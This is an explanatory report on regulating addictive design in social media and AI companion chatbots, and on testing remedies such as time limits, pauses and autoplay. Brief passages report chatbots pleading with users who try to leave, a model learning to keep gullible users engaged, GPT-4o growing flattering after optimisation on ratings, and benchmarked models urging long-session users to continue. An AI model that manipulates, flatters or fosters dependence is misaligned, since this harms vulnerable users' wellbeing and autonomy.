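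The limit on memory is easier to enforce than the rule on dependency, but its benefits are less certain. The Commission argues that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. In the month-long British trial, however, memory had no clear effect on how much adults liked a chatbot or on their health, whereas warmth clearly increased attachment. Children may respond differently. The proposal has an exception for safety because a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts could miss what the child meant the next day.

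### An off switch for everyone

The Commission's other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, would protect adults too. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let users turn off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or that they could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Including foreseeable effects matters for software that learns from engagement, because a company could not avoid the duty by showing that nobody had meant to make the product compulsive.

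According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, these two proposals are the first to put the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation. A less conspicuous clause may matter as much. EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", which normally involve buying something, whereas watching free videos costs no money. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal would make it explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Regulators could then treat tricks that keep people watching in much the same way as tricks that make them pay.

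The proposal would also ban manipulative interfaces in general and blacklist ten specific practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A chatbot that keeps pleading with someone who has said goodbye might fall under one of these rules, though a court would have to decide whether its replies are part of an interface.

The Commission considered requiring companies to keep attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published before the proposal, had asked for features that encourage people to spend time or money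 to be off by default.

Turning autoplay off by default could have a much larger effect than providing an off switch, even though both give people the same choices. Suppose only 10 users in 100 ever change a setting. The other 90 would keep autoplay if it started on and go without it if it started off, whatever they would have preferred.

Domínguez de Olazábal replies to the Commission that enjoying a service doesn't mean wanting its maker to keep testing ways to hold people online longer than they intended. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy law. She also worries that a company could use the off switch to defend a feature that the ban on manipulation might otherwise prohibit.

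She cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical users. Her objection to the business argument is stronger. If a feature earns money mainly from people who would never have turned it on, the lost revenue is part of the case for changing the default. The Commission's concern about users' experience is more convincing than the business argument, since some people who never touch their settings would enjoy autoplay.

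Technology companies opposed the Digital Fairness Act before the Commission had written it. In *Digital fairness* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued that existing law already covers addictive features and should be enforced, and that a new act would "merely duplicate" it. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made the same argument, but says it has only "surface appeal".

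These laws overlap but leave gaps. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. The new ban would apply to any business with an online interface. This difference could matter a good deal for chatbots, because a companion app that talks to one user at a time may well not count as a platform. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement are both insufficient to prevent harmful design.

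The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of roughly 450 million people. The estimate covers the whole proposal, including its rules on subscriptions and prices, so it is weak evidence of what an off switch alone would be worth.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the proposed law. But Parliament and the EU's member governments have yet to take positions, and the law would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so an off switch probably won't be compulsory before 2028.

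### China's rules on companion chatbots

China moved faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 on AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Rules on such services have been in force since July 2026. The draft let companies keep offering AI companions but restricted what they could design them to do, so talk of a Chinese "ban" is misleading, at least for adults. The draft indicates the regulator's aims, but not the exact wording now in force.

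Under the draft, providers could not design a chatbot to replace a user's social life, control their psychology or induce dependence. A chatbot had to remind people that it was not human, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship for minors required a guardian's consent. Providers also had to offer an easy way to exit, and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, which would rule out many of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

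Like Article 14 of the KIDS Act, the Chinese draft treated dependence as a design fault, but it also covered adults. It required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. To do that, a company has to continuously analyse people's most private conversations. A provider that can recognise a dependent user could also use that information to keep them, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do with gullible users.

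### American state laws

California's SB 243 applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could mistake it for a person, and must maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

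An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to addressing the claim that companies optimise for compulsion.

New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The law has no separate rules for minors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

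Both laws mostly address deception and emergencies. Deception is a real problem, but people can become attached to a chatbot without being deceived. ELIZA's first admirer had watched its creator build it, and the people who grieved for GPT-4o knew it was software. Someone who confides in a chatbot for an hour every night would also never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, prohibit platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and restrict notifications at night. Broadly, an addictive feed selects posts using information about the user. The New York law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

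This definition depends on whether a feed is personalised, not on how engaging it is. A feed would count as addictive if it ranked videos for each teenager by how glad they were the next day to have seen similar ones, but not if it showed every teenager the most-watched clips in the country. The laws probably still cover most of the feeds legislators had in mind, since companies generally personalise to increase use, but they would also discourage a company from building a better recommender for minors.

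Federal action has been more tentative. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though he said the national framework he wanted should not override state child-safety laws.

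### Verdicts and settlements

American courts have gone further than legislators in testing whether a product's design harmed people. For years such claims had little chance because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers for families and schools now argue that the companies' own design choices, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, caused the harm.

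In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled with her before the trial. The judge later refused to set the verdict aside, and the case is now on appeal.

The sum is trivial for Meta, whose apps take in $6 million from advertising about every 13 minutes, but the verdict matters because thousands of similar claims are pending. It is weaker evidence about users in general, because jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in one person's suffering. They could be right about her even if the average effect on users is close to zero, and a different jury could reject the next claim without contradicting them.

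In the same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of failing to protect them from sexual exploitation. The case was therefore less about optimising for engagement than about what Meta told parents and whom it allowed to contact their children. Another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October 2026.

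TikTok also reached a settlement in Alabama. European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their November case. Settlements can change a product faster than an appeal would, but they leave the legal questions unresolved.

In one of the best-known chatbot cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to her son's death.

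### Free speech, age checks and useful services

Companies' main legal defence in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Platforms argue that it covers ranking a feed, just as it covers a newspaper editor's choice of what to put on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court largely agreed about feeds that apply a platform's own standards for content. It did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A company therefore weakens this defence if it says that its software merely gives people what they click on.

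In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of California's feed law in place but blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes. It reasoned that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on the facts of each feed, so the industry group NetChoice could not have the law's restriction on such feeds struck down for all of them at once.

Design and content are also hard to separate in practice. A claim that endless scrolling is harmful always depends partly on what people scroll through, since scrolling through washing-machine manuals would harm nobody. In the EU's November case, officials insisted that they were not asking TikTok to remove anything, but they were concerned about repeated videos on sadness and body image, not on football. A rule about which signals a platform may use for ranking interferes less with speech than a rule about subjects, because it applies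 equally whatever a video is about.

A rule that protects only minors requires platforms to check adults' ages too, by asking for a document, estimating age from a photograph or inferring it from behaviour. California's feed law will require companies to make reasonable efforts to determine users' ages from January 2027. The European Parliament wants checks that are accurate and preserve minors' privacy, but these aims conflict when accuracy requires more personal data. The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act avoids this problem because companies must offer it to everyone and so don't need to ask users' ages.

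Companies may also respond to vague duties by withdrawing a service. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while facing lawsuits, and offered them its interactive Stories instead. Ending the chats is the surest way to prevent a teenager from becoming dependent on a chatbot. It also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who used it to rehearse a difficult conversation or had nobody else to talk to at night, and they are unlikely to sue over losing it.

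## Which limits and redesigns have worked when tested?

Companies, regulators and researchers have tested many remedies, including breaks, off switches and age limits, with very different results. Reminders that people could dismiss with a tap hardly reduced use in TikTok's own test, whereas a six-second wait before an app opened cut teenagers' use by about a third. Age limits have so far done less than their supporters hoped. Few of the tests examined wellbeing closely, so the evidence on use is much stronger.

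### Reminders and time limits

By default, TikTok prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes of use a day. When the company tested this prompt, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4 per cent. The figures come from internal documents that Kentucky quoted in a lawsuit and failed to redact properly, as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) report in *States probed TikTok for years*. TikTok also shows videos that tell people to take a break. One executive called them a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

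According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit alleges that TikTok did not count lower screen time as a sign of success and planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent, or about 11 minutes a day. TikTok replied that the complaint relies on misleading quotations and outdated documents. The state chose the quotations, but TikTok had no obvious reason to understate the tool's effect in private.

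A reminder may do better if it interrupts a long session. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied 104 people for a week, interrupting them whenever they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes. The phone either displayed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually faded the video, or vibrated more and more strongly. The pop-up stopped people soonest, and it worked best for impulsive people. But people who ignored it at first soon came to rate it badly, while ratings of the fading video held steady. The study had no comparison without interruptions, so it can't show how much time any of them saved.

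Limits that people set for themselves have a better record. In the time-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set limits used social media about 16 per cent less. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) explains that participants chose a daily limit for each app and usually could not override it immediately. The researchers did not require or pay anyone to set a limit, yet 89 per cent of those offered the tool used it, and participants were willing to pay to keep it afterwards. They also reported losing less sleep, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*.

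These limits differ from TikTok's prompt in that users chose them and could not easily lift them. In a small trial of an app called Wellspent, users also set their own limits, but they could dismiss the reminder when they reached one and carry on. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that they still spent less time on the apps they found most troublesome. So limits that users choose seem to help even when they are easy to ignore. However, the trial found no improvement in problematic social media use or in users' confidence in their self-control.

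### A short wait before the app opens

Other tools act before a session starts. An app called one sec makes people pause when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, then lets them continue or give up. TIME describes a six-week study of 280 users in which it cut the use of those apps by 57 per cent. People gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts, which alone would have cut use by only 36 per cent. They must also have tried to open the apps about a third less often, which suggests that the pause weakened the habit as well as stopping some openings.

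David Grüning, who led the study, is the lead scientist at one sec, which had an interest in the result. People who install such an app already want to use their phones less, so they might have cut down without it.

A government agency has since tested the same app on teenagers. For Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 people aged 13 to 17 used their phones normally for two weeks and then had one of three interruptions for four weeks:

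- *Waiting*: a six-second pause every time they opened a social media app.
- *Planning*: a question, every time, about how long they meant to stay, with reminders if they went over.
- *Reflection*: a question, every fifth time, about why they were opening the app and how they felt.

Waiting cut daily use by 36 per cent and planning cut it by 31 per cent, or about an hour for someone who had spent three hours a day. The effects lasted for the full four weeks. Reflection made little difference, but it appeared only a fifth as often, so the experiment wasn't a fair test of it. Waiting reduced the number of visits by 59 per cent and made the average visit 40 per cent longer. The pause seems to have prevented many quick checks without limiting how long people stayed once they got past it.

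The heaviest users cut down most. Planning reduced use by 36 per cent among teenagers with weak self-control and by 25 per cent among those with strong self-control. During school hours, both interruptions cut use by about 40 per cent.

The teenagers' satisfaction with social media did not change, nor did their wellbeing or their sense of connection with other people. If they gave up an hour a day and were just as satisfied, that hour can't have been worth much to them. But they weren't noticeably happier without it either, which is some evidence against the view that it had been doing them serious harm. An experiment of this size would easily miss a gain as small as the one people got from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

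### Switching off autoplay and endless scrolling

For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers asked half of 76 American subscribers to turn off autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds. They then compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months. People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter.

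They also waited about 24 seconds longer between episodes. Someone who watches four episodes would lose only 72 seconds that way, so most of the 17 minutes must have come from stopping earlier. Having to press a button seems to have given people a moment to decide that they had seen enough. Before they knew the results, participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience outweighed its effects. The study didn't measure what they did with the time they saved.

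Fewer experiments have tested endless scrolling on its own. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported 21 per cent less distraction after researchers disabled a set of attention-capturing features, including endless scrolling. In another, people had to interact with each post before they could scroll to the next. They paid more attention to the posts but found the constant tapping frustrating.

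| Change | Tested on | Effect on use | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Teenagers | 1.4% less | Not disclosed |
| Self-set daily limits | American adults | 16% less | Less lost sleep |
| Planning each visit | Danish teenagers | 31% less | No clear change in wellbeing |
| Six-second wait | Danish teenagers | 36% less | No clear change in wellbeing |
| Netflix without autoplay | American adults | 21 minutes a day less | Mixed views of the feature |

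Some of the gap between 1.4 and 36 per cent probably reflects who took part. The Danish teenagers had agreed to install an app that interrupted them, whereas TikTok tested its prompt on ordinary users.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Limits and pauses leave the feed's objective unchanged, but the researchers who compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed also tried changing it. They scored the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, giving a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger than Twitter's own selection, and its tweets had left people less angry, sad and anxious.

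The feed ranked by what people said they wanted also contained less political hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less abuse of the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained. Such ranking could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people hear mainly from those who agree with them.

Breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side seemed to fix this. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. The resulting feed matched people's stated preferences just as well, was much less divisive and did not strengthen the echo chamber. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the new feed in daily life, so the exercise can't show whether people would have come back to it.

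Platforms have better data on that question but publish little of it. In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom had experience with ranking at large platforms, reviewed the public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and evidence that adding survey answers and measures of quality increases it further. But changes in ranking rarely affected satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

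YouTube uses surveys in this way. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, said the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valuable. Because few people answer, it trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. This is close to adding next-day ratings to the scores of the shouting video and the brake video.

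The predicted rating is still a proxy for what users value, and a company can over-optimise it. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added a signal based on users' ratings. Ratings of a video collected the next day, or of a whole week of viewing, should be harder to game than a thumbs-up given straight after a reply.

The length of a test can also affect whether a redesign looks worthwhile. Facebook's data scientists reported in 2022 that when the company sent people fewer notifications, use fell at first but had more than recovered after about a year. A company that stopped the experiment after a month would have gone back to sending more. The result shows that sending fewer notifications can sometimes benefit the company, but not that people were glad of the extra use.

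### Rules and tests for chatbots

Users can dismiss ChatGPT's break reminders and carry on, as they can with TikTok's prompt, so there is little reason to expect a large effect. Developers have also published rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because we gain something from it and not because we feel compelled to. The constitution accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it.

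Outsiders can hold a company to rules of this kind, but they can only find out whether a model follows them by testing it. HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, uses 800 scenarios, some of them about people who have been chatting for hours or are using the chatbot to avoid other things. Nearly all the models encouraged such users to continue. When the testers instructed the models to disregard people's wellbeing, about two thirds became actively harmful. Many companion apps run on models trained by other companies, so an app's instructions may override the developer's good rules.

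The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues sent to companion apps could serve as a simpler benchmark, and the wellness app Flourish has already achieved a perfect result on it. A developer could easily repeat the test before every release. The test would miss a chatbot that says goodbye politely after a month of encouraging its user to depend on it.

Limiting a chatbot's memory, as the proposed EU KIDS Act would do for minors, looks less promising. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory moved people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by only 3 points out of 100, whereas warmth moved it by 14. Reducing warmth would therefore do more to reduce attachment.

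Memory may matter more on a companion app, where a chatbot can draw on what a user has confided over years instead of a month of short sessions. The prospect of losing those memories could also make it harder for users to switch to another app, but the trial did not test this.

### Gaming curfews and Australia's age ban

Governments in East Asia tried legal limits on gaming long before the current laws on social media. From 2011 South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers estimated in 2017 that the curfew had added about a minute and a half to teenagers' sleep. Children could log in with a parent's details or play on their phones, which the law largely exempted. The government abolished the curfew ten years after introducing it.

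In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the rule, and published the results in 2023. They found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play after the rule as before it. Their data came from one part of the industry and did not identify which players were minors, so a rise among adults could have hidden a fall among children. The study also did not cover the much stricter 2021 limit, which allows minors to play only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for an hour a day.

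Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents for over two years, and its first results cover the first three months. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* gives these figures for children aged 10 to 15:

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
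| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform at all | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 3 |

Ministers could point to the larger drop reported in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026), which cites eSafety research in which account ownership fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. The article also reports that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts. But closing accounts matters less than reducing use, since children can watch without an account or borrow someone else's.

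An independent study of 408 adolescents also found little change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of under-16s in the study were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The ban may therefore have prevented a small rise among the younger group, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the study had so few participants.

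The two studies give different accounts of why children were still online, but both can be true. eSafety asked children why they still had their own accounts, while the independent study also counted those who used different ones. The independent researchers found clear evidence of evasion, with 15 to 19 per cent of adolescents reporting that they had used a fake account. eSafety found that relatively few children relied on workarounds, and that about half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not checked their age. For most children, the immediate problem was weak enforcement by the platforms. The government has since announced plans to double the maximum penalty, according to Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026).

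Children reported using messaging services more and playing online games more often, though perhaps not because of the ban. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Time with friends and family stayed about the same, as did problems such as going without sleep. Four in five children were still using the platforms, so these results can't show what would happen to children who lost access.

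### Defaults and tools that people choose

People use a control much more when it is offered to them directly. Almost nine in ten participants used the time limits that Allcott and colleagues offered, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use the ranking controls that platforms provide. At the time of the autoplay experiment, Netflix subscribers could turn autoplay off only in a web browser, although 92 per cent of participants usually watched on a television.

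Changing a default doesn't always help. TikTok's prompt was on by default and still had almost no effect, probably because people could dismiss it with one tap. Turning autoplay off by default would be different, because the next episode wouldn't start until the viewer acted. The best default for a time limit is less obvious, since people want different amounts of time. Asking every new user to choose a limit, with no figure filled in, might combine the high uptake of the American experiment with the benefit of letting people choose for themselves.

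### Why one company may not want to go first

TikTok has internally described itself as in an "arms race for attention", according to Allyn and colleagues. State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) quotes another internal document on how advertising creates "incentives for companies to grow at the expense of their users". The state, as plaintiff, alleges that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce time on the app, including safety changes. That allegation is consistent with the plan to redesign the time limit if it worked too well.

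Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on each of two similar video apps. One app removes autoplay and loses 12 minutes, and three quarters of that time, or nine minutes, goes to its rival. People who left Facebook moved the same share of their Facebook time to other apps. The first app's owner loses a fifth of its advertising time, but users spend only three fewer minutes a day on the two apps combined.

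If a rule makes both apps remove autoplay, each gets between 48 and 57 minutes, depending on how much time still moves between them. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and users save between 6 and 24 minutes. A rule that binds all the close competitors can therefore be better for users and for a company that wanted to make the change anyway. The rule has to cover the products that people would switch to, or users will spend the saved time on those instead.

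A company that limits engagement before its competitors do doesn't always lose by it. Facebook's experience with notifications suggests that use can recover, and a subscription business loses little when people watch less, as long as they keep paying. In the month-long chatbot trial, the warm versions lost most of their lead in engagement, so a company offering a cooler chatbot would be at less of a disadvantage after a month than on the first day. But it may struggle to survive that long if users try both products once and choose the warmer one.

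Tools such as one sec avoid the problem of competition, because people can apply the same pause to every app on their phone. But they can't free anyone from a collective trap, since a teenager who cuts down alone still misses whatever the rest of the class is discussing. A ban covering everyone of the same age might do so if platforms enforced it. Three months into Australia's ban, children's own use had barely changed, but fewer believed that most people their age used social media, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out.
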